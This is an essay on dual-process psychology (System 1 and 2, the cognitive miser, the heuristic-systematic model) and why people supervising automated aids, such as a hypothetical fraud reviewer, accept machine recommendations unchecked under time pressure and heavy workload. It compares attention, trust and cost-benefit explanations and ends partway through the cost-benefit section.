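# Cognitive misers and automation: dual-process accounts of how people supervise automated systems under pressure

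## Two kinds of thinking, the cognitive miser and the supervisor's job

Dual-process theories in psychology divide human thinking into two kinds, one fast and nearly effortless, the other slow and deliberate. Researchers who study how people work with machines use these theories to explain why people supervising automated systems quite often miss mistakes they had the means to catch. A pilot watching an autopilot, a nurse answering a monitor's alarm and a recruiter reviewing applicants ranked by software are all there partly to catch the machine's mistakes. According to dual-process theories, they miss some because checking takes effort and people are sparing with effort. The theories also predict that people will check less when they are busy or in a hurry.

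A recruiter in a hurry might approve a bad ranking that she would have rejected on a quieter day. This does not mean that her way of thinking changed, because she may have deliberately judged that a check was not worth the minute it would take. Most of the data are records of decisions, so they do not directly show the thinking that the theory describes.

### System 1 and System 2

The two kinds of thinking are best known as System 1 and System 2. *Of 2 Minds*, an extract from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), describes System 1 as automatic and quick, with little or no effort and no sense of voluntary control. People use it to read a word on a billboard. System 2, which they use to fill in a tax form, takes effort and attention, and works less well when attention is diverted.

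One of his examples involves both systems. Faced with 17 × 24, most people see immediately that 123 and 12,609 are implausible, but they cannot rule out 568 without some work. To reach the right answer, 408, they have to hold one partial result in mind while they compute another. That uses working memory, the small store in which a person keeps and manipulates information for a few seconds. System 2 depends on this store, while System 1 makes little demand on it, so it is unsafe to attempt the multiplication while turning left into heavy traffic.

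System 1 includes learned skills as well as instincts. A chess master sees a strong move without searching for it because long practice has made the recognition automatic, and an experienced operator presumably reads a familiar display similarly. But even seeing takes some attention. Kahneman describes an experiment by Christopher Chabris and Daniel Simons in which viewers of a short film count one basketball team's passes. Halfway through, a woman in a gorilla suit crosses the court and is in view for nine seconds. About half of the viewers miss her, and at first they are sure that she was never there. Anyone whose job is to watch a screen could miss something in the same way.

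Kahneman writes about the two systems as if they were characters in a story, which he admits his colleagues consider a sin. He calls the systems useful fictions. When he writes that System 2 does a multiplication, he means that mental arithmetic is voluntary and takes effort.

Keith Stanovich introduced the labels "System 1" and "System 2" in 1999, but he and Jonathan Evans, another psychologist who helped build the theory, have since given them up. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) object that "System 1" sounds like a single thing, when it covers emotional reactions, learned associations, overpractised skills and much else. They prefer "Type 1" and "Type 2", which name kinds of processing and leave open how many brain systems produce them.

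Other writers had listed a dozen or so contrasts between the two types (fast and slow, unconscious and conscious, biased and correct), but Evans and Stanovich also treat very few of these as defining. A Type 1 process is autonomous, which means it runs when its trigger appears, whether or not the person wants it to. It also needs almost no working memory. A Type 2 process relies heavily on working memory and involves what Stanovich calls cognitive decoupling, which means keeping a supposition separate from what one believes. For example, an operator is decoupling when she asks herself what a gauge would show if its sensor had failed.

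Everything else on the list is a correlate, something that usually accompanies one type but need not. Speed is one of these correlates, which matters for research on automation because a quick approval does not prove that Type 1 thinking produced it. People can also reason quickly and casually. A wrong answer does not prove it either, since Type 1 processing works well where practice has taught people reliable cues, and Type 2 reasoning can go wrong. Some critics doubt that even this narrower distinction holds. The older labels are still the common ones, and they do little harm as long as they refer to kinds of processing and not to parts of the brain.

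### The bat-and-ball problem

Evans and Stanovich, like Kahneman, hold a default-interventionist model, in which System 1 supplies an answer first and System 2 only sometimes steps in to correct it. The psychologist Steven Sloman proposed instead that both kinds of thinking run side by side and any conflict is settled at the end. Evans and Stanovich reply that the fast process would then have to wait for the slow one, and that working memory is too limited to use on every question.

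The standard illustration is a short arithmetic problem. A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

Most people think of 10 cents. Kahneman and Shane Frederick, who discussed the problem in 2002, explained that $1.10 separates naturally into a dollar and 10 cents (quoted in Drossbucket's 2018 blog essay *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited*). But if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Write *b* for the price of the ball in dollars. The bat then costs *b* + 1.00, so *b* + (*b* + 1.00) = 1.10, which gives 2*b* = 0.10 and *b* = 0.05. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05.

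On the default-interventionist account, the figures in the problem bring "10 cents" to mind without effort, along with some feeling that the answer is right. If the feeling is strong, the person writes the answer down. If it is weak, or if she is someone who likes to check, she compares 10 cents with a dollar, finds a difference of 90 cents, and has to hold back her first answer while she works out another. Evans and Stanovich note that people who feel confident in a first answer spend less time rethinking it, even on tasks where confidence is unrelated to accuracy.

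*Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) observes that nearly everyone who avoids answering "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem gives the correct answer, 5 cents, so the arithmetic is not the obstacle. The paper also reports several signs that the wrong answer comes to mind first. Some people who solved the problem had written 10 cents in the margin and crossed it out, and nobody had crossed out 5 cents in favour of 10. Those who answered 10 cents guessed that 92 percent of people would get the problem right, while those who answered 5 cents guessed 62 percent, presumably because they had been tempted by the other answer. People also did far better on a problem of the same form without an obvious split, in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. The crossed-out answers are the most direct evidence, but only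 about the people who wrote them, since someone who answered 5 cents and left the margin clean may never have thought of 10.

Frederick combined the problem with two others to make the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each problem has a tempting wrong answer and a correct answer that takes some thought. In one of the added problems, 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, and the question is how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets. The tempting answer is 100 minutes, but the correct answer is 5. In the other, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, so it covers half the lake on day 47, not day 24. Of 3,428 respondents, most of them university students, a third solved none of the problems and 17 percent solved all three. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where scores were highest, 48 percent did.

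### From cognitive miser to motivated tactician

Toplak, West and Stanovich (2011), in *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks*, describe people who fall for the bat-and-ball problem as behaving like cognitive misers. A cognitive miser spends as little mental effort as a task seems to allow. Toplak and her colleagues trace the idea back at least to the 1970s, but the phrase became common through *Social Cognition*, a 1984 textbook by the social psychologists Susan Fiske and Shelley Taylor.

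In *Social Cognition evolves*, Fiske and Taylor (2020) look back on that book and recall that psychologists at the time explained social behaviour either by broad motives, such as a drive for consistency, or as the reasonable decisions of a rational actor. The new field deliberately left out motivation to see how much cognition alone could explain. In their model, people had little processing capacity and took shortcuts to save it. In one early study, people watched the same conversation from different seats and credited the speaker they were facing with more influence over it. In another, observers could remember that a woman had made a certain comment but not which woman.

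Cognitive misers do sometimes pay closer attention. In Fiske's doctoral research, people looked longer at photographs of unusually unpleasant or extreme behaviour than at photographs of the mildly agreeable behaviour they expected. But the model did not account for people's goals in thinking, and Fiske and Taylor now call it "a bit bloodless". By the 1991 edition they had amended it to the motivated tactician, who sometimes takes shortcuts and sometimes thinks hard, depending on her goals. For example, a shopper needs to know very little about a cashier, but she pays closer attention if he turns out to be the friend of a friend.

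Under the amended account, a person supervising a machine is a tactician who checks more when she has a reason to, rather than a miser who does the least checking the task seems to allow. If she skimps on a dull shift, she may not skimp on a dangerous one. People also differ in need for cognition, which is how much they seek out and enjoy effortful thinking. But more effort does not always improve judgment. Moskowitz (2005) warns in a textbook chapter, *Dual-Process Models*, that people can work very hard to defend a belief they already hold.

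### What a supervisor does

Someone making a decision without automation looks for trouble, works out what is wrong, thinks of possible responses, picks one and carries it out. Automation takes over some of these steps. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, describe how many operators have moved from taking an active part in a task to monitoring a machine that performs it.

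A pilot flying by hand notices that the aircraft is drifting, decides how much to correct and moves the controls. When the autopilot is on, it detects and corrects the drift, and the pilot's job is to judge whether it is doing this properly. Little prompts her to make that judgment, because the aircraft keeps flying without her input.

Alarms replace the supervisor's own search for problems. A nurse on a ward without monitors goes from bed to bed looking for patients who are getting worse. On a ward with monitors, she can do other work until an alarm sounds, then decide whether it is genuine and how to respond. Unless she makes a point of it, she does not check on the patients whose monitors are silent.

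Other machines go further and recommend a choice. An automated aid gives a person a warning, diagnosis or recommendation but leaves the final decision to them. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) reports an online experiment that simulated this arrangement on a small scale with 260 participants. What appeared to be a hiring algorithm scored the applicants for two jobs, and participants could edit the scores and then request changes to the final selection. A recruiter without software would have had to read the applications, decide what mattered and compare the candidates. The participants were given a finished comparison and only had to leave each score alone or change it.

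Some participants saw scores that contained an ethnic bias, and about 60 percent of them did not report it when the researchers asked. As a group, those who saw biased scores still changed more scores than those who saw unbiased ones. The minority who noticed the bias may have made the extra changes, or people may have corrected individual scores without seeing the pattern.

The recruiter and the pilot both have the final say, but to remake the whole decision they would have to redo the work the machine is meant to save them.

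### Automation bias, complacency and the kinds of error

Automation bias means using a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach take their definition from Mosier and colleagues, who described automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A driver who follows her satnav and ignores the road signs shows the bias even when the route is good.

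A driver makes a commission error when she follows an automated recommendation that is wrong. For example, her satnav's map is out of date, and she turns into a street that closed last month. This is a commission error whether she turned without thinking or thought about it and decided wrongly.

An omission error occurs when someone misses a problem because the automated system did not report it. For example, someone who proofreads a letter by looking for red underlining will miss "form" where she meant "from". Merritt and colleagues instead use the term for a failure to act on an accurate signal. Because these definitions describe nearly opposite situations, counts of omission errors from different studies may not be comparable.

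Complacency is monitoring an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants. If a baby monitor drops its connection twice a week and the parents never check the connection light, they are complacent even on nights when the connection holds. Some researchers infer complacency only when someone has missed a failure. Merritt and colleagues find this somewhat circular, because the definition then includes the outcome that complacency is supposed to explain. The alternative is to compare how often a person looks with how often they ideally should, which requires working out the ideal. Merritt and colleagues see the core of complacency as a shift of attention from the automated task to manual tasks, which may be sensible when the machine is very reliable.

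Reliance, a more neutral word, is the degree to which a person's decision follows the machine's output, whether that output is right or wrong. Overreliance is following the machine when it is wrong and the person could have found that out. A shopper at a self-checkout overrelies if she pays for the same carton of milk twice with both entries on the screen in front of her. If the fault had left no visible trace, she would have relied on a wrong total without overrelying. Under-reliance is rejecting the machine's output when it is right, as when a cook distrusts an accurate meat thermometer and ruins the roast. A warning that makes people suspicious of a machine can reduce overreliance while increasing under-reliance, so a study that counts only overreliance can make general distrust look like better judgment.

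### Time pressure and workload

Time pressure means having less time for a decision than the person would choose to take. Workload is the total demand that a person's current tasks place on attention and working memory. The two are easy to confuse because busy people are usually short of time. Moskowitz lists them separately among the things that restrict thinking: many simultaneous tasks, a deadline, and a task that is difficult in itself.

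Time pressure and workload can occur separately. A loan officer who has fifteen seconds to accept a single recommendation is under time pressure but has hardly any other workload. A night operator who watches four processes, keeps a log and answers the telephone may have no deadline for any one decision and still have little working memory to spare.

Evans and Stanovich describe two laboratory methods for holding System 2 back, which match the two cases. Experimenters either make people answer quickly or give them something to remember while they reason. Both methods increase belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. The bias is strong even without them. In experiments from 1983, people accepted an invalid argument 71 percent of the time when its conclusion was believable (some addictive things are not cigarettes), but only 10 percent of the time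 when it was unbelievable (some millionaires are not rich people). Evans and Stanovich argue that speed and memory load do more than make the task harder, because added difficulty alone should lead to more random guessing, whereas people lean further towards what they already believe.

Time pressure and heavy mental load can produce similar results, but they interfere with checking in different ways. A deadline can cut off a check that someone has already begun, while a heavy load can keep her from holding in mind the facts she needs for one, however much time she has. At work the two tend to occur together, since a controller with six tasks has less time for each. An experimenter who adds tasks without adding time therefore changes both, and cannot tell from the results which one mattered.

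## How dual-process theory explains unchecked acceptance

A hypothetical bank employee reviews card payments that software has flagged as suspicious. The software recommends blocking or releasing each payment and gives a one-line reason, but she makes the final decision. She has 120 cases in an eight-hour day, or four minutes each.

She needs one minute to glance at a case on the screen and ten to check it properly, because a proper check involves reading the account history, looking up the merchant and perhaps telephoning the customer. With 120 cases in a 480-minute day, she has time to check at most 40 properly and must decide the other 80 at a glance (40 × 10 + 80 × 1 = 480), even if she never takes a break. Dual-process theory tries to explain how she makes those quick decisions, and why she may not do even the 40 checks she has time for.

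Unlike someone solving the bat-and-ball problem, an operator supervising an automated system already has an answer on the screen. Her response depends on whether she has a view of her own and whether it matches the system's answer.

### When she has no view

The reviewer has no hunch about whether a $340 payment to a supplier of boat parts in Tallinn is normal, so the system's recommendation takes the place of the first answer that System 1 would usually supply. She can accept it with almost no System 2 effort, but catching a mistake would take a great deal, because she would have to start an investigation that nothing had prompted and work out from scratch what a normal payment to such a firm looks like.

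*Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* (2025), a theory paper from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, proposes that people who know little about a system use their general beliefs about software as information, and rely on those beliefs less as they learn more about the system. Some experimental evidence suggests that people without a view of their own rely on the machine. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022), people agreed with an AI's predictions 71 percent of the time when the researchers had anonymised the material, which left people without strong intuitions, and 54 percent of the time when they had not.

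People with no view of their own can still think carefully before accepting an AI's recommendation. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to think aloud while they made judgments with an AI's help, such as whether a stranger earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants who admitted that their intuition was weak tended to study the AI's explanation more closely. They deferred if they found nothing wrong with it or could not make sense of it. One looked at an explanation for a long time before feeling "more comfortable relying on the AI prediction". The participants were highly educated, many had experience with machine learning, and a moderator was prompting them to talk, so they probably thought harder than a tired reviewer would. A decision log would still record their acceptance in the same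 way as a careless click.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, distinguish cognitive offloading, in which a person hands part of a task to a tool such as a calculator but keeps reasoning, from cognitive surrender, in which the person adopts an AI's answer as their own with little or no scrutiny. They expect surrender to be especially likely when people are short of time, know little about the subject or trust AI a lot. They also argue that AI now amounts to a "System 3" outside the brain, but two-system theory arguably already accounts for a cognitive miser who accepts an outside answer.

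### When her hunch agrees

The next flagged purchase is a $900 television, bought at three in the morning in a city the customer has never visited. It looks like fraud to the analyst, and the software recommends blocking it. She becomes more confident and blocks the purchase. To catch a mistake here, she would have to question an answer that already felt right and then matched the software's recommendation.

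Pennycook, Fugelsang and Koehler (2015), in *What makes us think?*, give a reason why people seldom do this. They point out that earlier dual-process theories made System 2 responsible for monitoring System 1, so System 2 had to be running already in order to start itself. They propose instead that a problem can bring several intuitive answers to mind at once, and that conflict between them triggers deliberate thought. The reviewer has no conflicting intuitions about the television, so nothing triggers deliberate thought.

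An experiment by Maheswaran and Chaiken fits the dual-process explanation. People who thought the task was unimportant processed information carefully only when it was incongruent, while those who thought it was important did so either way. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that people with a strong intuition decided more quickly when the AI's output matched it, sometimes without looking at the AI's explanation.

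Agreement from a second source is often a good reason to feel surer, but only if that source is independent. If the software flagged the television because of the hour and the city, and the reviewer is suspicious for the same reasons, its agreement gives her very little new evidence. The recommendation may also have partly shaped her suspicion, because she saw it before she had thought about the payment. People are more likely to agree with an AI's decision when they see it before forming their own, a tendency known as anchoring.

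### When her hunch conflicts

She then sees a $600 payment to a school outfitter, with a recommendation to block it. It is late August, and she thinks a parent is buying uniforms. Her judgment conflicts with the recommendation, and she either deliberates or defers to it.

Pennycook and colleagues use a standard problem to show what can happen next. A study tested 995 nurses and 5 doctors. Paul, picked at random from the thousand, lives in a beautiful home in a posh suburb and invests a lot of time in his career. Is he more likely to be a nurse or a doctor? The description suggests a doctor, but nurses far outnumber doctors in the group. In earlier experiments, people who answered "doctor" took longer than people did on a version in which the description fitted the larger group. They had apparently noticed the conflict and spent time on it, but still gave the stereotyped answer.

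So a conflict can start deliberate thought without determining its outcome. Pennycook and colleagues distinguish rationalisation, in which a person uses the extra thought to support the answer she already favoured, from decoupling, in which she sets that answer aside. The reviewer decouples if she supposes that the software is wrong, asks what the account would look like in that case, and finds the same outfitter in last August's payments. It would take less effort to rationalise, by reflecting that a thief might have children too, and block the payment. She would then have used System 2 a little, but only to justify accepting the software's judgement. She could also defer with hardly any thought, because she thinks the software has processed far more fraud cases than she has.

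She could instead overrule the software just as quickly. One participant in Chen and colleagues' study felt they knew something about truck drivers' pay and immediately decided to ignore the AI's prediction.

Conflict is also the easiest case to measure. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, takes up a proposal from a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues to count "negative consultations", in which someone changes a correct first judgment to follow a wrong recommendation. This separates the machine's influence from mistakes the person would have made alone. But if all three of the reviewer's payments were genuine and she blocked them all, the measure would count only the payment for the uniforms, because she had no first judgment about the boat parts and her first judgment about the television was already wrong.

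### Why the software's answer suits a cognitive miser

A cognitive miser wants an acceptable answer for little effort, and the recommendation gives her one before she has started thinking. It is also usually right. If it is right 95 percent of the time, 6 of the recommendations for her 120 cases are wrong. If she spends 400 minutes checking 40 random cases perfectly, she will find two errors on average, or one for every 200 minutes of work. The other 38 checks will confirm the recommendation. She would do better if her hunches led her to the right cases, but a hunch can help only when she has one and it conflicts with the recommendation.

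In the dual-process account, a reviewer drifts into checking very little without weighing whether more checking would be worth the effort, so she may keep the habit on days when the software is doing badly. Cost-benefit explanations of reliance instead treat checking very little as a deliberate choice.

The wording of a recommendation can also make her less inclined to check it. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (Lau, Low and colleagues, 2025) lists fluent language, an authoritative tone and a credible-looking interface as cues that encourage people to accept AI output uncritically. For example, "Spending inconsistent with customer profile" sounds like a fluent, plausible reason for blocking a payment even when the payment is genuine.

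The reason also gives the reviewer an easier question to answer. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, point out that people who receive a finished recommendation have to reason backwards from it. The reviewer asks whether "block" is defensible instead of asking who made the payment, and blocking a suspicious payment is nearly always defensible.

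Repetition makes unchecked acceptance more likely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies dual-process theory to people who supervise AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks and occasionally stop to ask for permission. Users approve so many of these requests that they stop paying close attention, which the paper calls approval fatigue. Experienced developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct if it passes its tests. Mitchell and colleagues argue that System 1 predominates in routine decisions and that people do not easily switch to System 2 in the middle of a task. If so, the fraud reviewer handles the 87th case in the way that suited the previous 86. This is a position paper, and it describes the evidence about coding agents as early, but fraud reviewers face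 the same long run of similar requests.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the human preference for mental shortcuts as a strong predictor of automation bias. This is fairly indirect evidence for the dual-process account. It suggests that people who prefer shortcuts follow machines more, but it doesn't show what they were thinking when they accepted a machine's output.

### Versions from research on persuasion

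Two related theories from research on persuasion fit the reviewer's situation well, because a recommendation with a reason attached is a small persuasive message.

The social psychologist Shelly Chaiken developed the heuristic-systematic model. *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken and Ledgerwood, 2015) defines systematic processing as an attempt to understand all the available information through careful thought. In heuristic processing, people notice a simple cue and apply a rule they have learned, such as "experts know best". Someone reviewing software's output might apply the rule that the software is usually right.

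The model is more precise about when people stop thinking than the idea of a cognitive miser is. People prefer the easier mode, but they also want a certain level of confidence in their judgment, which Chaiken and Ledgerwood call the sufficiency threshold. They stop thinking once their confidence reaches this threshold. Until then, they think harder if they are able to.

Suppose the reviewer wants to be 90 percent sure (*T*) and the recommendation alone makes her 95 percent sure (*C*), so she accepts it. Then her manager forwards a complaint from a customer whose card failed at a hospital, and she decides she needs to be 99 percent sure. Her confidence is now four points too low, so she opens the account history. She would also open it if *T* had stayed at 90 but the bank had warned her that the software was performing poorly on a new type of card, because *C* might then drop to 80. A strict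 cognitive miser would respond to the complaint only if it made checking easier, so in this respect the model is closer to Fiske and Taylor's motivated tactician.

Chaiken and Ledgerwood trace the idea partly to an experiment Shelley Taylor published in 1975, which in hindsight resembles a study of automation. Women saw photographs of three men, and some received false readings of their own bodily reactions that suggested a strong preference for one of them. Women who did not expect to meet any of the men based their attractiveness ratings on the readings. Those who expected to meet one in a few weeks had a reason to judge for themselves. The readings did not affect their ratings, and there were signs that they had looked at the pictures longer and more critically.

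In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980), readers who expected to discuss a topic later were more persuaded by six arguments than by two, and the writer's likability made no difference to them. Presumably a reviewer who has to defend her decisions would likewise pay more attention to the reason for a recommendation than to its source. But the later chapter includes the number of arguments among the simple cues that people use as shortcuts. If the bank's software gave six reasons instead of one, she might weigh all six or just be impressed by the number.

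The model allows for motives other than accuracy. A reviewer who believes that her manager dislikes overrides may follow the rule "go along to get along", and if she does think hard, it may be about how to justify agreeing. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) notes that people can also use a heuristic consciously, as part of careful reasoning. In the same paper's examples, someone judging an AI may lack the ability to think carefully, because of limited mental capacity or limited knowledge of AI or the subject, or may lack the motivation, because the expected gain is too small for the effort.

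The elaboration likelihood model similarly contrasts a central route, on which people examine the content of a message, with a peripheral route, on which they rely on surface cues. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, use it to explain why recruiters might accept an AI's ranking of applicants. In their account, people take the peripheral route under time pressure, or when information is limited or ambiguous, and the central route when they have enough time and care about the result. Automation bias belongs to the peripheral route. Kupfer and colleagues therefore measured how intensively people verified the recommendations as well as how good their final choices were. On the fraud desk, the equivalent would be to record which pages the reviewer opened and for how long. This would be better evidence of how she thought than her decisions are, although she could have a page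 open without reading it.

### How time pressure and workload shift the balance

If the bank doubles the queue to 240 cases, or two minutes each, the equation becomes 10*n* + (240 − *n*) = 480, and she can properly check at most 26 cases, about one in nine, down from one in three. She can reason as well as before. She can still notice that the payment to the outfitter looks innocent and work out how to confirm it, but she has to stop before she finishes, or she sees that she won't finish and never starts.

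The result of an unfinished check depends partly on how the bank has set up the software. Van Rooy (2024), in *Human–machine collaboration for enhanced decision-making in governance*, describes several levels of automation, including systems that act only when a person approves and systems that act unless a person vetoes. If the software blocks every payment she does not veto, running out of time has the same effect as accepting its decision. If it needs her approval, she can leave the case undecided, though the queue will grow.

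Time pressure does not necessarily lead people to accept the software's answer. Her hunch about the uniforms was also fast, and with ten seconds left she might act on it and release the payment. Dual-process theory implies that time pressure favours fast answers over slow ones, but it does not predict which of two fast answers will prevail. This may be one reason why the evidence on time limits and automation bias is inconsistent. *Stuck on Suggestions* interprets that inconsistency as a sign that the effect depends on the task.

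Unlike time pressure, workload can interfere with a check even when she has time for one. Suppose she has the original 120 cases again, but must also answer customers' messages and remember to ring a branch manager at eleven. The bank extends her day so that she still has ten minutes for a check when she wants one. She opens the account history and starts comparing this August with the previous one. A message arrives, and by the time she has answered it, she has forgotten what she was comparing. To decouple, she has to keep in mind the recommendation, the supposition that it is wrong and the facts that would decide between them, but the messages and the telephone call have taken up the working memory she needs.

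The load may also act earlier. If she is thinking about the branch manager, she may never take in the outfitter's name, and then she has no hunch that conflicts with the recommendation. In that case, the dual-process account closely resembles explanations based on attention alone.

Some supervisory jobs impose a heavy mental load even without side tasks. Mitchell and colleagues observe that someone approving an AI agent's steps has to judge each one as an expert would, foresee its side effects, and keep track of the agent's plan, its current state and what it has already done.

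McGuire and Bernkopf (2023), in *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation*, similarly distinguish having too little time from having fewer mental resources because of stress. They raised stress without shortening the time for decisions and found no overall change in how often people relied on an AI partner. Results obtained with deadlines may therefore not carry over to other kinds of pressure. The remedies should differ too. A hurried reviewer needs more minutes per case, but extra time would do much less for a reviewer who is also answering messages and needs someone else to take them over.

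### Five predictions

The account leads to five predictions about people who supervise automated aids.

1. Under pressure, people check less. This follows most directly from the theory, and researchers can test it by recording what people look at, whether or not the machine is right. It does not quite measure System 2, however. Lau and colleagues point out that checking can become routine with practice, so a reviewer who opens every account history out of habit may keep doing so when she is too busy to think about what is in it.

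2. Under pressure, people accept more wrong advice. This needs the further assumption that the machine's answer prevails when people stop deliberating, and her own hunch may prevail instead. It also needs the skipped checks to be ones that would have exposed an error. The first prediction could therefore be true and this one false.

3. Both effects grow when checking takes more effort. If a proper check took the reviewer two minutes instead of ten, she would have time to check every case with 120 in the queue, and still just enough with 240. With ten-minute checks, doubling the queue cuts the share she can check from a third to a ninth. There is a limit, because if a check is so laborious that she never does one even on a quiet day, pressure has nothing left to reduce.

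4. Reflective people are less affected. Someone who scores well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, or has a high need for cognition, should be readier to question a first answer and put up with the effort of replacing it. But this is mainly an advantage in motivation, and in the heuristic-systematic model motivation is no use without ability. If the reviewer has ten seconds, it hardly matters how much she enjoys thinking. A severe deadline might even cost reflective people more than others, since they have more checking to lose, so the prediction is safest for moderate pressure.

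5. Measures that prompt deliberation reduce acceptance of wrong advice. Explanations were an early hope, but they have often increased overreliance. Liu, Suma Rosenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?*, recount that researchers at first put this down to people judging the AI's suggestions by Type 1 shortcuts instead of engaging with the explanations. A stronger measure is to hide the recommendation until the reviewer has recorded a decision of her own. This should help most where the recommendation would otherwise have shaped her hunch, because it gives a conflict the chance to appear. It should help least with the boat parts from Tallinn, where she would have to write down a guess and would probably give it up as soon as she saw the software's answer.

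## Rival explanations and disputes about dual-process theory

A reviewer may block a payment without opening the account history for reasons other than saving effort. She may have been reading a customer's message when the case came up, she may trust the software because it has worked well for her, or she may have judged that ten minutes on this case would be wasted. Researchers have built accounts of reliance around each of these explanations, and the accounts differ on what would make her start checking. Dual-process theory also has critics within psychology, some of whom doubt that thinking divides into two kinds.

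### Where attention goes

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias in 2010 and argued that attention is central to both. An operator with several tasks has limited attention, so if the automated task has run smoothly for weeks, she gives more of it to her manual tasks. When the machine fails, she is either looking elsewhere or looking at the right gauge without taking in the reading, much as viewers of the basketball film missed the gorilla.

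Parasuraman and Manzey's review also covers three explanations that other researchers had offered for automation bias. The first is the cognitive miser explanation, that following a prominent recommendation saves people a wider search for information. The second is that people treat machines as authorities, often crediting them with better powers of analysis than their own. The third is that people who share responsibility for a job with a machine may try less hard, as people sometimes do in a group when nobody can tell who contributed what. They allow that all three may play a part, but argue that automation bias also depends on the same shifts of attention as complacency.

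An operator may make a commission error because she sees the evidence against the machine but gives it too little weight, or because she never takes it in. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, report that Parasuraman and Manzey found little evidence on which of these usually happens.

If attention is the cause, taking away the reviewer's other tasks should restore her checking, even if each check takes as much work as before. A cognitive miser would still skip a ten-minute check, even with no other tasks. The evidence goes somewhat against the attentional account, at least in its simplest form. A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Jovchevski and colleagues cite, found automation bias in people who had only one task, such as looking for cancer on scans or interpreting heart traces.

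A defender of the attention account could reply that attention also wanders within a single task, or settles on the part of the scan that the software has marked. That seems right, but it makes the account harder to distinguish from dual-process theory. If "attention" includes the effort of holding a supposition in mind while looking for evidence against it, the term covers much of what dual-process theorists mean by System 2.

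### Trust

Parasuraman and Manzey emphasize attention, but they also describe complacency and automation bias as responses "induced by overtrust in the proper function of an automated system", so Jovchevski and colleagues class their view as an overtrust account.

Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, is the standard treatment of trust. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, and several steps separate the two. The reviewer believes that the software catches most stolen cards. This belief leads to trust, trust leads to an intention to accept the software's recommendations, and the intention usually leads to acceptance. Other things can interrupt this sequence, and Lee and See mention operators who trust an automated system and intend to use it but do not have time to switch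 it on. Researchers therefore cannot infer trust directly from reliance.

Trust can go wrong in more than one way. It is well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. It has poor resolution when large differences in the machine's ability produce only small differences in trust, as it would if the fraud software's accuracy fell from 99 to 80 percent and the reviewer's trust hardly changed. Trust can also be more or less specific. The reviewer might trust the software with supermarket purchases but not with payments abroad.

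The cognitive miser account cannot explain why some operators reject automation, since doing a machine's work by hand does not save effort. Lee and See describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. The trust account explains this rejection as distrust, and the opposite failure, when crews leave a faulty autopilot in charge, as overtrust.

The trust explanation also makes different predictions. Trust should follow a machine's reputation and track record, so the reviewer should check more after seeing the software make a bad mistake, whether or not she is busy. But people do not always trust a machine less when its record is poor. In a 2002 study by Dzindolet and colleagues, described by Jovchevski and colleagues, participants learned that an automated aid had made twice as many errors as they had. An explanation of why the aid might err increased their trust in it.

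Linda Skitka and her colleagues, who did some of the early experiments on automation bias, preferred the cognitive miser explanation. They found only a weak relationship between believing that computers make better decisions and committing commission errors, although the same belief had strongly predicted compliance in their earlier study. They attributed the difference to how easily participants could find contrary evidence. In the earlier study it was all readily available, so finding it took little vigilance. When information is harder to get, they argued, vigilance and effort matter more than beliefs about authority. On the fraud desk, the reviewer's response to a warning sign on the same screen might then depend on her trust in the system, and whether she opens the account history might depend on how much effort she makes.

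Jovchevski and colleagues draw a related distinction between weak and strong automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the machine without consulting evidence that contradicts it, while in the strong form she follows it despite having attended to that evidence. The cognitive-miser explanation fits the weak form much better, because in the strong form the person has already done at least part of the work of checking.

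Their best example of the strong form is an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024). Participants judged from another player's record whether that player would cooperate in a game, then received advice before deciding whether to cooperate themselves. Among those who had judged cooperation very unlikely, 6 percent cooperated without advice, and 44 percent did when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged them to. Advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect. A wish to avoid thinking about the record doesn't explain this well, since they had just thought about it, but they could still have been avoiding the effort of working out why the advice conflicted with their judgment.

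### When a check is worth making

The cost-benefit account treats a check as a small investment. Checking pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, *d* is the chance that a check would find the error, *L* is the loss if nobody finds it, and *c* is the cost of checking.

In an invented example for the fraud desk, the software is wrong in 2 percent of cases, a check finds 70 percent of its errors, and an error that gets through costs the bank $500. A check therefore saves the bank 0.02 × 0.7 × $500 = $7 on average. On a quiet morning it costs $4 of the reviewer's time, so she should make it. By the afternoon there is a backlog, and the cost rises to $9 because every minute on one case delays all the others, so she should skip the check.

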